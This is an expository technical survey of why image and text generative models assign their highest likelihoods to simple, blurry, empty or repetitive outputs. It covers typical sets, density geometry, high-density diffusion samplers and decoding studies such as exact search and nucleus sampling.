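Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, measured how much of the likelihood such local patterns account for. They compared each pixel with the average of its 3 by 3 neighbourhood, estimated how common each difference is, and added up the log-probabilities over the image. This crude score has a rank correlation above 0.83 with Glow's likelihood. Likelihoods from small Glows trained only on patches of 8 by 8 pixels have a correlation above 0.95 with the full model's. Full Glows trained on CIFAR-10, SVHN or a much larger general collection rank images almost identically, with correlations above 0.96 for every pair.

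Schirrmeister and colleagues' most telling experiment separates texture from content. A Fourier transform splits an image into waves, each with an amplitude and a phase. They combined the amplitudes of one image with the phases of another. The result looks much more like the phase image, but its likelihood has a correlation above 0.8 with that of the amplitude image and below 0.05 with that of the phase image. They also adjusted images to maximize likelihood while holding fixed the part of Glow's representation that encodes overall shape. The images kept their shape, but their fine detail blurred.

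Architecture affects which images a model scores higher. After training on clothing, a Glow with fully connected layers, which have no built-in preference for nearby pixels, scored clothing above digits in 81 per cent of random pairs. The usual convolutional Glow did so in 15 per cent. Yet the fully connected model compressed clothing much worse, at 4.8 bits per dimension against 2.9 for the convolutional one.

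Kirichenko and colleagues found no such failure on tables of data, which have no neighbouring pixels. The failure also mostly disappeared when they trained flows on features from an image classifier instead of pixels, although the CIFAR-10 flow still correctly ranked only 73 per cent of random pairs of one CIFAR-10 image and one SVHN image.

Neighbouring pixels resemble each other in nearly all photographs. A network that learns this can predict a smooth image very well even if it has never seen anything like it, which entropy alone does not explain.

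### High density with little probability

A model rarely or never generates the simple images that it scores highly, and their predictable pixels don't explain why. The region around these images is too small to hold much probability. Kamkari and colleagues attribute its small size to a low local intrinsic dimension, which means that an image can vary in only a few directions without leaving the region of high density.

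Their example is a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions. One represents the training data and has a large standard deviation $\sigma$ in two directions and a very small one, $\varepsilon$, in the third. The other represents simple foreign data. It is wide in only one direction, and only a small fraction $\delta$ of samples come from it. At their centres, the foreign Gaussian is denser than the training one by a factor of about

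$$\delta \cdot \frac{\sigma}{\varepsilon}$$

With $\sigma = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and $\delta = 0.001$, it is ten times as dense, although it produces only one sample in a thousand. Each further direction in which the foreign data do not vary multiplies the density by another $\sigma/\varepsilon$. With thousands of dimensions, $\delta$ can be so small that no such image would ever be sampled, and the density can still be higher.

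Training does little to prevent this. Reserving 0.1 per cent of the probability for foreign images raises the training loss by only 0.0014 bits per image. Kirichenko and colleagues also prove that for any bounded density and any finite set of foreign images, there is another density that gives the training images the same values, and so has the same training loss, but gives the foreign images arbitrarily high values.

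The geometry also explains why the foreign images that score high are mostly simple ones. Complex foreign images vary in many directions, so a high density around them would usually come with a lot of probability, and the model would generate them. In a flow that Kamkari and colleagues trained on clothing, the high-scoring digits had lower estimated dimensions than the clothing, as this predicts.

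Still, the argument shows only that a model can have a dense region around digits, not that it will. Kamkari and colleagues acknowledge that this might look like an unbelievable coincidence, and they rely on local pixel patterns to explain it.

### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, question whether a density ranking means anything. An invertible function changes the numbers that represent an image without losing any information. But the density falls where the function stretches the space and rises where it squeezes it, as in a normalizing flow.

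Suppose 90 per cent of the data lie evenly between 0 and 0.5, and 10 per cent lie evenly between 0.5 and 1. The densities are 1.8 and 0.2. Stretching the left half to a length of 0.95 and squeezing the right half into 0.05 changes the densities to about 0.95 and 2. The right half now has the higher density, although every data point is as common as before.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that changing coordinates can produce almost any ranking by density. For any continuous positive score with a lower bound above zero, some change of coordinates makes the density equal to that score at every point. Another change swaps the densities of two given points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. They argue that if being unusual is a property of the object in the picture, it should not depend on the choice of coordinates, so density alone cannot define it.

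This is a sound objection to treating density as a measure of normality, but it is a weak explanation of the bias, because it allows any ranking of images and doesn't predict that simple ones come first. It also doesn't apply directly to discrete data, where relabelling the possible outputs leaves their probabilities unchanged. PixelCNN assigns probabilities to discrete pixel values and has the same bias, so the choice of coordinates cannot be the main cause. Le Lan and Dinh reply that discrete data also involve arbitrary choices, such as how to divide text into tokens.

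### Is the model simply wrong?

Another view is that the models misestimate the likelihood of these images. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, argue that the distribution behind CIFAR-10 would never produce an image of a house number, even over infinitely many samples. Such an image has a true density of zero under that distribution, so a perfect model would give it a log-likelihood of minus infinity. On this view, a high likelihood must be an estimation error.

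*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) suggests that foreign images may lie where the density is high but the total probability is small. Zhang and colleagues object that if this were true of the real data distribution, the two sources would overlap, and no method could separate them perfectly. A wrong model could even separate them better than the true one. For example, a model proportional to $p(x)/q(x)$, where $p$ is the true density and $q$ the foreign one, misrepresents the data, but by a classical theorem no other score separates the two sources better.

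Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept part of this. If the sources do not overlap and the model is perfect, the divergence is infinite, and low entropy cannot give the foreign images a high likelihood. Since real models do give them high likelihoods, imperfect fit must play some role. Le Lan and Dinh are less willing to assume that the sources do not overlap, since even the slightest Gaussian noise in the data would make them overlap.

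Kamkari and colleagues reject poor fit as the explanation because a model's own samples also score below the simpler images from other datasets. A model fits its own samples perfectly, so the problem doesn't require a mismatch between model and data. Both explanations are partly right. A model that assigns high density to house numbers is wrong about CIFAR-10, but that region can hold so little probability that the error doesn't affect the samples or the average fit. Zhang and colleagues stress that even minimal estimation error can cause the failure.

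The fully connected Glow fits clothing much worse and yet ranks digits correctly, so average fit does not explain the ranking. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) notes that some energy-based models, which learn a score without having to normalize it, also give these foreign images lower likelihoods, although its experiments suggest that the models' densities are inaccurate there. The ranking depends on where a model makes its errors, which in turn depends on the architecture.

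Estimation error explains less about rankings within CIFAR-10. Those photographs all come from the same source, and the true distribution may well be denser around the simple ones.

### Training on a single image

The single-image experiments of Lu and colleagues are a hard test for these explanations, because a Glow or iGPT model trained on only one cluttered photograph still assigns the highest likelihood to simple images.

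Entropy is compatible with the result but does not predict it. It limits the average score under any model, however little data the model was trained on, but it does not imply that simple images will score near that limit. The geometric and coordinate arguments are also compatible with the result without predicting it. The variance formula does predict the result, since it holds for any weights, but it should then also hold before training, and an untrained Glow has only part of the final ranking. The noise experiment has also already ruled out variance as the cause.

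This result is a problem for the estimation-error explanation. A model trained on one photograph is a terrible model of CIFAR-10, so if haphazard errors produced the ranking, it should differ greatly from a well-trained model's. The ranking barely changes, so the errors must be systematic, which makes this explanation hard to distinguish from one about architecture.

Local prediction explains the ranking best, because a single 32-by-32 photograph contains 1,984 pairs of adjacent pixels in each colour channel, which is plenty for learning that neighbours tend to be similar. PixelCNN++ is the exception and a problem for this explanation, since it also predicts pixels from nearby pixels and yet loses the ranking. If it overfits the colours and texture of its one image, as Lu and colleagues suspect, then the ranking also depends on which local structure the network learns. Training on one photograph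 with its pixels shuffled would test the explanation. If local similarity is the cause, the ranking should disappear in iGPT, and in Glow only the part that comes from the architecture should remain.

### Simple functions and simple inputs

"Simplicity bias" usually refers to something else, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain that tendency through code length. To send someone the labels of $N$ images, one can send a model and then the corrections that it needs. The best model minimizes

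$$L(p) + N \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(p^*_x\,\|\,p_x)$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and the divergence is the average number of bits wasted on each label. Suppose a rule based on colour takes 1,000 bits to describe and wastes 0.5 bits per label, while a rule based on shape takes 5,000 bits and wastes 0.1. The colour rule is cheaper up to 10,000 examples, and the shape rule is cheaper after that. Marty and colleagues report that networks trained on coloured digits switch between features in the order that this calculation predicts.

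A preference for simple functions does not have to be a preference for simple inputs. The uniform distribution over all possible images is about as simple as a function can be, but it gives a grey square and random noise the same score, 8 bits per value.

There is one firm connection, though. A description of a model, followed by a set of images encoded with that model, is a complete description of the images. Its total length cannot be less than that of their shortest description:

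$$L(p) + \sum_i -\log_2 p(x_i) \;\ge\; K(x_1,\dots,x_n)$$

Here $K$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs the images. If the model has a short description, it cannot give high likelihoods to many complex images. A network trained on one photograph has a short description, even with millions of weights, because the training program, the random seed and the photograph are enough to rebuild it. If these take a million bits, they add only 100 bits per image when divided among the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, each of which takes more than 10,000 bits under Glow.

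So a network trained on a single image cannot make complex images probable in general. Like entropy, this inequality only limits the probability of complex images, so something else must raise the probability of simple ones. In flows, that seems to be mostly local prediction. The cause is much less clear for I-JEPA, which favours simple images without computing pixel probabilities. Lu and colleagues regard the general cause as an open problem.

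## Why is the most probable output not a typical one?

Image models assign their highest likelihoods to pictures they almost never generate. In most distributions over long sequences or many dimensions, not only those learned by neural networks, the mode (the single most probable output) looks very different from the outputs that sampling produces, which make up the typical set. Coin flips show how large the difference can be.

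### A coin that favours heads

Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time and someone flips it 1,000 times. Heads is more likely on every flip, so the most probable sequence is 1,000 heads in a row. Its probability is $0.6^{1000}$, which corresponds to a code length of 737 bits. Any particular sequence with 600 heads and 400 tails has probability $0.6^{600} \times 0.4^{400}$, or 971 bits, so the all-heads sequence is about $2^{234}$ times as probable.

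In 1,000 flips of a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most probable sequence is all heads, but its probability is only about $10^{-222}$, so nobody will ever see it. Only one sequence is all heads, whereas about $2^{966}$ sequences have exactly 600 heads, and together they come up 2.6 per cent of the time. Sequences with 570 to 630 heads come up 95 per cent of the time. Replacing a tail with a head shortens the code by only 0.585 bits, so all of these sequences have code lengths within 18 bits of the entropy, which is 971 bits.

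Theis (2024), in *What makes an image realistic?*, gives the standard definition. A sequence $x$ of $N$ flips is typical if

$$\left|-\tfrac{1}{N}\log p(x) - H\right| < \delta$$

where $H$ is the entropy of one flip and $\delta$ is a small tolerance. However small the tolerance, the probability that a random sequence is typical approaches 1 as $N$ grows. The coin's bias can be tiny too. Theis imagines a program that simulates a very slightly biased coin. If it printed nothing but heads, we would suspect a bug, although that is its most probable output.

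### The centre of a Gaussian

The same thing happens with continuous values. Take 3,072 independent numbers from a standard Gaussian, as many as a CIFAR-10 image has. The log density at a point $x$ is a constant minus $\|x\|^2/2$, so it is highest at the centre, where all the numbers are zero. But the squared distance of a sample from the centre is a sum of 3,072 squares that average 1 each. Samples therefore lie about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4$ from the centre, and 99 per cent of them fall between 53.6 and 57.2. The log density at the centre is 1,536 nats higher than at a typical sample. (A nat is the unit that natural logarithms give, about 1.44 bits.)

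Samples fall far from the centre because there is so little volume near it. Halving the distance from the centre, starting at 55.4, multiplies the density by about $2^{1662}$ but divides the volume of a thin shell at that distance by $2^{3071}$.

If the numbers were pixel values, the centre would be a uniform grey image and the samples would look like static. An image in which every number equals 1 is also uniform, but its distance from the centre is exactly $\sqrt{3072}$, so its log density is typical. A check on log density alone would accept it. Theis notes more generally that pushing an image toward a typical log density under this Gaussian only adjusts its contrast. The check is useless for a fair coin, because every sequence of 1,000 flips has the same probability and all of them are typical, including 1,000 heads. A typical likelihood is necessary for a realistic output, but not sufficient.

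### Photographs spread more widely

In both examples the log-likelihoods of the parts average out because the parts are independent, unlike the pixels of a photograph. Suppose that before each run of 1,000 flips someone chooses at random between the 60 per cent coin and one that lands heads 90 per cent of the time. Code lengths then cluster near 972 bits and near 470 bits, and practically none are close to the entropy of about 721 bits. Photographs are a bit like this, since a whole picture can be plain or busy.

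Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli found in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* that the log-probabilities their model gives to small ImageNet photographs cover a broad range. Sparse images have the highest values and heavily textured ones the lowest. As probability density rises, the volume of images at that density shrinks by almost the same factor, so no single density level holds nearly all the probability.

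Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) report in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* that the log-likelihoods of samples from one of their CIFAR-10 models have a standard deviation of 0.49 bits per dimension. For a Gaussian with the same number of dimensions, it would be 0.018. *Shaping Useful Noise* (2026) scored collections of synthetic images with an ImageNet model and found that in some collections the likelihoods vary too little.

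The typical set of photographs is a wide band rather than a thin shell, but the images with the highest density are still far outside it.

### What image models have at their peaks

To find these images, Karczewski and colleagues changed how a diffusion model samples. A diffusion sampler starts from noise and moves step by step along the gradient of the log density, the direction in which density rises fastest. Two standard samplers produce the same distribution if the model is exact. One follows the gradient and adds some fresh noise at each step, while the other follows it half as strongly and adds none. The new sampler combines the stronger pull with the absence of noise:

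| Sampler | Pull along the gradient | Fresh noise |
|---|---|---|
| Random | $g^2\,\nabla \log p$ | Yes |
| Deterministic | $\tfrac12 g^2\,\nabla \log p$ | No |
| High-density | $g^2\,\nabla \log p$ | No |

Here $p$ is the density of images at the current noise level, and $g$ depends on how quickly the sampler removes noise. Because nothing counteracts the stronger pull, the image drifts toward higher density.

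The user picks a threshold noise level. An ordinary sampler runs from pure noise down to that level, and the high-density sampler finishes the image. Ideally, the high-density sampler would reach the most probable clean image given the half-finished one. For Gaussian data it does this almost exactly, and if it starts from pure noise, it ends up near the centre of the distribution.

For real images it is an approximation. The exact equation has another term, which involves third derivatives and the inverse of a matrix of second derivatives. Including that term would make each step take at least 6,000 times as much computation for a CIFAR-10 image, and about 400,000 times as much for a 256 by 256 pixel image. The equation also assumes that the mode moves smoothly as the noise level falls, and Karczewski and colleagues give an example in which it jumps.

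The approximation still finds images with extremely high probability density. On CIFAR-10, at several noise levels, none of 512 ordinary completions of the same half-finished image was as probable as its output. The next table gives average negative log-likelihoods in bits per dimension, which can be negative for densities. Thresholds are fractions of the model's time scale, on which 1 is pure noise, and they are not comparable between models with different noise schedules.

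| Training images | Ordinary samples | High-density samples (threshold) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.17 | 2.65 (0.3), 0.24 (0.7) |
| ImageNet, 64 by 64 | 3.16 | −2.10 (0.0125), −2.74 (0.05) |
| Faces (FFHQ), 256 by 256 | 1.01 | −4.01 (0.3), −2.58 (0.5) |
| Churches, 256 by 256 | 0.77 | −1.15 (0.3), −0.66 (0.5) |

For faces, the largest gap is 5.02 bits per dimension, or nearly a million bits per image. Ordinary face samples have a standard deviation of 0.41 bits per dimension. The high-density samples are about 12 standard deviations away, so it is not surprising that ordinary sampling never produces them.

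The images vary with the threshold, which is the noise level at which the high-density sampler takes over. A high threshold produces a blank image. A middle one produces a cartoon with clear outlines and flat areas of colour, even though the training collections contain no cartoons. A low one produces a blurred photograph.

A likely reason is that the sampler fills in whatever is still undecided with the plainest option. At high noise nothing is decided, in the middle the layout is fixed but the texture is not, and near the end only fine detail remains. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) reports a related pattern in a model of clothing images. As the noise increased, the model's modes lost the details of individual items and merged into a few coarse prototypes. These were modes of noisy images, though, whereas Karczewski and colleagues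 were looking for clean ones.

The cartoons are probably not the images with the highest density. A higher threshold leaves more of the image undetermined, so a perfect search should generally find a higher density. The sampler does this on CIFAR-10, but on faces and churches it finds lower densities at higher thresholds, and the blurred images have higher density than the cartoons. The approximation seems to get stuck before it reaches the highest densities.

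Stable Diffusion 2.1, a full text-to-image system, also produces cartoon-like or blurred pictures under this sampler, even when each prompt starts with "A photo of". Since it works on a compressed representation, the effect is not limited to small pixel models. The evidence for this system is visual, because the likelihood comparison does not include it.

### Blur and file size

Karczewski and colleagues then tested blur directly by applying it at six strengths to 192 face photographs that the model had not trained on. The strongest blur left little but patches of colour. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blur raised it more.

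They also report a 97 per cent correlation between likelihood and compressed file size, with smaller files scoring higher. That figure covers 192 original images and their 1,152 blurred copies. Including the blurred copies can make the link look stronger than it is among sharp photographs, just as the extremes can in the pooled correlations of Serrà and colleagues.

*Devil is in the Details*, a follow-up by the same three researchers (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2025), reports a lower correlation of up to 84 per cent, apparently without any added blur. They used EDM2, a model of ImageNet photographs at 512 by 512 pixels that also works on a compressed representation. The correlation peaks at a moderate noise level and is weaker for clean images. Like Kamkari and colleagues, they link the density of simple images to their low intrinsic dimension.

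### Climbing the likelihood pixel by pixel

One way to find a mode is to adjust an image's pixels to raise its likelihood. Dalal, Li and Taori (2019), in *Autoregressive Models*, tried this with a PixelCNN++ model of handwritten digits. They started from real digits, random noise, and plain black, grey and white images. All of the images picked up noise, and those that started as grey or random noise also developed lines that locally resembled pen strokes but never formed a digit.

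The real digits went from 0.6 to 7 bits per dimension within a few steps, although they looked the same as before. Their likelihood had collapsed instead of rising, so this experiment doesn't show what the most probable images look like. Dalal and colleagues attribute the failure to the shape of the likelihood surface. A good autoregressive model puts nearly all its probability on a very thin set of images, so the gradient is close to zero almost everywhere else. In a two-dimensional example, they show that the gradient is large only in two narrow strips beside the data.

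They had run into the problem while trying to use likelihood as a training signal. Their network translated coloured digits into black-and-white ones, and PixelCNN++ scored the results in place of the usual adversarial classifier. The network learned to draw lines instead of digits. Its score improved from 8 to 3 bits per dimension, still far from the 0.8 of real digits. When they started from a network that could already translate well, this training added faint lines to the background.

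Images with much higher likelihoods could be found without any search. A PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 encodes an all-black image in 0.008 bits per dimension and an all-white one in 0.16, while unseen photographs take 2.92. Because PixelCNN++ gives probabilities rather than densities, these numbers can be converted into frequencies. The whole black image takes about 25 bits, so the model should generate it roughly once in 25 million samples. That is rare, but far more likely than the coin's $10^{-222}$, and vastly more likely than any particular photograph, which takes nearly 9,000 bits.

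The same model did badly at recognizing realistic images. Dalal and colleagues describe an adversarial generator's pictures as visually indistinguishable from real ones, but the model assigned them 6.52 bits per dimension. As the generator trained, its pictures steadily improved, but their likelihood hardly changed.

### Density as a control for detail

If density falls as detail rises, changing the density should change the amount of detail. Users of diffusion models already had a crude way to do this. A deterministic sampler turns each starting noise into one particular image, and multiplying that noise by a number slightly below 1 gives an image with the same content but less detail. Karczewski and colleagues call this prior guidance. In the Gaussian example, it moves the starting point inward from the shell, toward higher density.

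Higher density for the noise does not guarantee higher density for the image, because the sampler stretches and squeezes space along the way. They therefore derive a condition, which they call score alignment:

$$\nabla\log p_0(x_0)^{\top}\, \frac{\partial x_0}{\partial x_T}\, \nabla\log p_T(x_T) \;\ge\; 0$$

Here $x_T$ is the starting noise and $x_0$ the finished image. The matrix in the middle converts a small change in the noise into the change it causes in the image. The condition holds if moving the noise toward higher density does not lower the density of the image. It can fail in principle, but it held for 97 per cent of starting noises in a CIFAR-10 model and for all those tested in EDM2.

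Prior guidance cannot aim for a particular log density, so they also developed density guidance, which can. In a flow with velocity $u$, the log density of a moving image changes at the rate $-\operatorname{div} u$, where $\operatorname{div} u$ is the rate at which the flow expands the space around the image. Density guidance adds a push along the gradient:

$$\tilde u = u + \frac{\operatorname{div} u + b}{\|\nabla\log p\|^2}\,\nabla\log p$$

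The log density then changes at exactly the rate $b$, and $\tilde u$ is the closest to $u$ of all the velocities that achieve this.

$b$ must be chosen carefully because the network has learned only from typical noisy images. If the sampler forces the density too high or too low partway through, the network's predictions become unreliable and the image turns into nonsense. Karczewski and colleagues avoid this by keeping the image at its target percentile of log density, such as the 99th, at every noise level. But images of different subjects, such as foxes and whistles, have clearly different ranges of likelihood, so a table of percentiles for one class would not suit another. For such cases, the paper adds a version that works without the table.

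Within the typical range, density mostly determines how much detail an image has. In the examples from Stable Diffusion and EDM2, images at one end of the range are smooth and those at the other are richly textured, with the same subject and composition, and neither end is simply better.

### High likelihood with bad samples

So far the comparisons have been between outputs of a single model. One might still expect that a model with a higher average likelihood on real data would produce better images. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, show that this need not be so. Take a good model $p$ and a useless one $q$ that produces only noise, and build a mixture that uses $q$ for 99 per cent of its samples. The log-likelihood of any image under the mixture satisfies

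$$\log\left[0.01\,p(x) + 0.99\,q(x)\right] \;\ge\; \log p(x) - \log 100$$

A model can have an excellent likelihood even if 99% of its samples are noise. The mixture's log-likelihood is at most $\log 100$, or about 4.6 nats per image, below that of the good model it contains. For CIFAR-10 that is 0.002 bits per dimension, whereas good and bad models can differ by thousands of nats.

Conversely, a program that stores the training images and returns them with imperceptible noise has perfect samples but gives new photographs a terrible likelihood. If $q$ is that program, the mixture almost always produces realistic images, and its log-likelihood is again at most 4.6 nats below that of $p$. Theis and colleagues conclude that likelihood and the appearance of samples are largely independent. The mixture with noise would still be useful for some tasks. Given half of a photograph to complete, it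 would rely almost entirely on $p$, because noise is very unlikely to produce the visible half.

This argument is about the likelihood of real data. The noise would show up at once in the model's likelihood for its own samples, since each noise image takes about 8 bits per value. Training the mixture to raise this self-likelihood would shift probability away from $q$ and make the samples much better, at least at first, so such training can help a model that produces many bad samples.

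### Why avoiding low density helps

Ordinary diffusion models have a milder form of this problem. In *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on points from a two-dimensional branching shape, and many of its samples landed outside the shape. In an image model, such outliers would be broken pictures. The researchers attribute the outliers to the training objective, which heavily penalizes a model for missing any of the data. A model with limited capacity therefore spreads its probability too widely, including over regions where it has seen few examples and learned little.

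The usual remedy is guidance, which replaces the gradient of the log density with

$$\nabla\log p_1(x) + (w-1)\,\nabla\log\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

where $p_1$ is the main model, $p_0$ is a weaker one and $w$ is greater than 1. In the common version, classifier-free guidance, $p_0$ is the model without the prompt or class label. Karras and colleagues instead use a smaller and less trained version of the same model. Both models spread too widely, but the weaker one does so more, so the ratio pulls samples back toward the data.

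FID measures image quality as the distance between the statistics of generated and real images, so lower is better. For a small EDM2 model of ImageNet, guidance by the weaker version improved FID from 2.56 to 1.34, compared with 2.23 for classifier-free guidance. Without class labels, FID improved from 11.67 to 3.86. *Self-Guidance* (2024) gets a similar effect without a second model by comparing the model's predictions at two noise levels. It also needs a suitable guidance strength, because suppressing outliers has to be balanced against fidelity to the data.

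Guidance raises the ratio of two densities, which has a different effect from raising density itself, so these results don't show that denser images are better. Karras and colleagues also consider multiplying the gradient of $\log p_1$ by a number above 1. Images made this way tend to have less variety, oversimplified details and monotonous texture. The high-density sampler is the case where that number is 2, because it doubles the gradient term in the deterministic sampler, and it produces cartoons and blurry images.

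Image quality therefore rises and then falls as density increases. Images at very low densities are broken, and raising the density removes these failures. At very high densities, images lose their detail and finally their content. Karczewski and colleagues accept the case for avoiding low densities, but conclude that a good sampler should avoid very high ones too.

Low-density images can also be good ones. Sehwag, Hazirbas and colleagues (2022), in *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models*, steered a diffusion model toward rare images. Steering hard toward rarity alone produced poor images, but steering toward realism as well produced images that were both unusual and convincing. They measured density in the features of an image classifier because the diffusion model's own likelihood estimates did not agree with other measures of density or with human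 judgment.

Which images are most likely depends on the representation used to estimate density. *Understanding the (un)interpretability of natural image distributions using generative models* also estimated density from deep features, and the most likely images then showed a large, well-defined object instead of a small one on a plain background. Within the airplane class, density no longer depended strongly on image complexity.

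## Are the most probable texts also the simplest?

A text can be simple because it is short, repeats itself, or uses wording that would fit almost anywhere. Lu and colleagues suggest that their finding about images extends to text, where likely strings tend to be repetitive or empty of content, but they report measurements only on images. Most of the evidence on text comes from research on decoding, the step that turns a model's token probabilities into text. Many decoding methods search for the most probable text, on the assumption that it will also be good.

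### Short texts

If each token has probability 0.9, a text of 10 tokens has probability 0.35 and a text of 100 tokens has probability 0.00003. A model ends a text by producing a special end token, and it can produce this token before any others. If the probability of producing it first is 1 in 10,000, the empty text is nearly four times as probable as the 100-token text, even though the model predicted every token in the longer text with high confidence.

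The usual search methods cannot show how often this happens, because they can miss the most probable text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step. Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial texts, extends each one by every possible token, and keeps only the most probable results. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, developed a search that always finds the most probable text. It follows one continuation at a time and stops extending it once its probability drops below that of the most probable complete text found so far. This is safe because adding tokens cannot raise a text's probability.

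They applied it to a model that translates English into German, using 2,169 test sentences. BLEU measures how much a translation overlaps with a human one, and higher scores are better.

| Search | Missed the most probable translation | Empty translations | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam search, 10 partial texts | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

Stahlberg and Byrne found that the most probable translation was empty for over half of the sentences they tested, and for almost all of those longer than 40 tokens. A larger model that translated better still gave the empty translation the highest probability for 25.8 per cent of sentences. Beam search gave good translations only because it failed to find the most probable ones. Requiring translations to be more than a quarter as long as the source didn't help much, because many were still less than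 half as long.

They concluded that the model was at fault, but Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, put more of the blame on searching for the most probable translation. They drew 1,000 random translations of each sentence from models for three language pairs. The samples were about as long as human translations, whereas beam search usually produced shorter ones. On sentences similar to the training data, the samples included an empty translation for only 7 to 29 per cent of inputs, and for those inputs it appeared about 1.2 times in 1,000 samples. Depending on the language pair, the 1,000 samples accounted for an average of only 16 to 58 per cent of the total probability. Even the most probable translation is therefore a poor summary of what such a model has learned.

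Eikema and Aziz preferred minimum Bayes risk decoding, which picks the sample that most resembles the others. An empty translation resembles almost none of the other samples, so it isn't picked even if it is the most probable output. On test data this method scored 28.8 on METEOR, another measure of translation quality, against 28.6 for beam search. But a single random sample scored only 22.4, so favouring probable translations helps up to a point.

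### Dividing by length

Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens gives the same score to the two texts whose tokens each have probability 0.9. Stahlberg and Byrne tried this with exact search on about half of their test sentences. The translations returned to roughly the right length, and BLEU rose from 27.2 to 36.4. But beam search without the division had reached 37.0, so fixing the length did not make the highest-scoring translations the best ones.

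Dividing the log-likelihood by length also rewards padding. If a text has 10 tokens with probability 0.5 each, adding 90 tokens with probability 0.99 each lowers its total probability from 0.00098 to 0.00040 but raises its average probability per token (the geometric mean) from 0.5 to 0.92. The padded text then scores higher than a 100-token text in which every token has probability 0.9.

Repetition is an easy source of such tokens. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, found that GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from that year, gives a phrase a higher probability each time it recurs, so a loop becomes more likely to continue with each repetition. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including random ones.

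They then had the model continue the openings of web documents, producing 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each decoding method. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with a phrase repeated at least three times. Perplexity in the table is 1 divided by the average probability per token, so a low value means predictable text.

| Text | Perplexity | Repetitive passages |
|---|---|---|
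| Human | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 partial texts | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Random sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling, 95% | 13.13 | 0.36% |

Tokens from beam search had an average probability of about 0.68, compared with 0.08 for human text. The beam search passages also resembled one another more than human passages did, a sign of generic wording. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, draws each token only from the smallest set of tokens that make up 95 per cent of the probability. Its output is close to human text on both measures.

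Wider beams produced less repetition, but largely because the texts became shorter. With beams of 64 or more partial texts, GPT-2 tended to stop immediately. Repetition and shortness are therefore partly alternatives, since the search returns the empty text if it can find it, and loops score highly when the text has to continue.

In human text, a few predictable tokens are also usually followed by an unlikely, more informative one, while in beam search output the probability of each token stays high. Holtzman and colleagues connect this with the philosopher Paul Grice's observation that people avoid stating the obvious. They conjecture that larger models trained in the same way will not solve the problem. But the gap in probability between human text and beam search output need not come from anything special about language, because a typical long series of flips of a coin biased toward heads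 is also far less probable than a series of all heads.

### The likelihood trap

In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020), Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues removed the effect of length by making every text exactly 30 tokens long. They selected 100 continuations that covered a wide range of likelihoods under GPT-2 and had 146 crowdworkers rate them. The ratings rose with likelihood up to a log-probability of about −58, or a probability of about 0.14 per token, and then fell. Zhang and colleagues call this the likelihood trap.

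In one of their examples, a sensible continuation of a report about an American football team had a log-probability of −74. A more probable continuation, at −14, soon started copying the report's opening sentence. A much less probable text, at −229 and for a different prompt, was a string of names and gibberish. The exact point at which quality starts to fall is uncertain because there were only 100 texts, averaged in groups of five, but the fall among the most probable texts is hard to explain by length.

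Fewer than 0.5 per cent of random samples lie beyond the turning point. Zhang and colleagues built a sampler that discards those texts and favours the more probable of the rest, but it did poorly against methods that work token by token. Likelihood was a weak guide to quality even after they had removed the texts for which it was most misleading.

In *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) propose that text seems human when its information content, measured as negative log-probability, is close to the entropy. They reason that text with very little information is dull and text with too much is hard to follow. Their criterion is much like membership of the typical set, although language models don't meet the formal conditions for that concept.

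To test the idea, Meister and colleagues collected human ratings of stories and summaries, some written by people and others generated with several decoding methods. They estimated the entropy for each prompt from 100 samples. Texts whose information content was within one standard deviation of the entropy were rated significantly higher than the rest, and the worst-rated texts tended to have far too little information. The evidence is weaker for texts with too much information, because several of the decoding methods search for probable text, which contains little information. Random samples can also be close to the entropy and still be incoherent.

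### Locally typical sampling

A text can reach the right total by mixing dull passages with nonsense. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Typical Sampling*, therefore apply the idea to each token. At every step, their method computes the entropy of the next-token distribution and ranks the tokens by

$$\left|\,-\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}) - H_t\,\right|$$

where $H_t$ is that entropy. It starts with the tokens closest to the entropy and adds more until their probabilities sum to a chosen threshold. It then rescales these probabilities and draws a token.

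Suppose one token has probability 0.4 and six others have 0.1 each. The entropy is 2.52 bits. The likely token carries 1.32 bits, which is 1.20 away from the entropy, and each of the others carries 3.32 bits, which is 0.80 away. With a threshold of 0.6, the method keeps the six less likely tokens and drops the most likely one. Nucleus sampling with the same threshold would keep the most likely token and two of the others. When the model is nearly certain of the next token, the two methods make the same choice.

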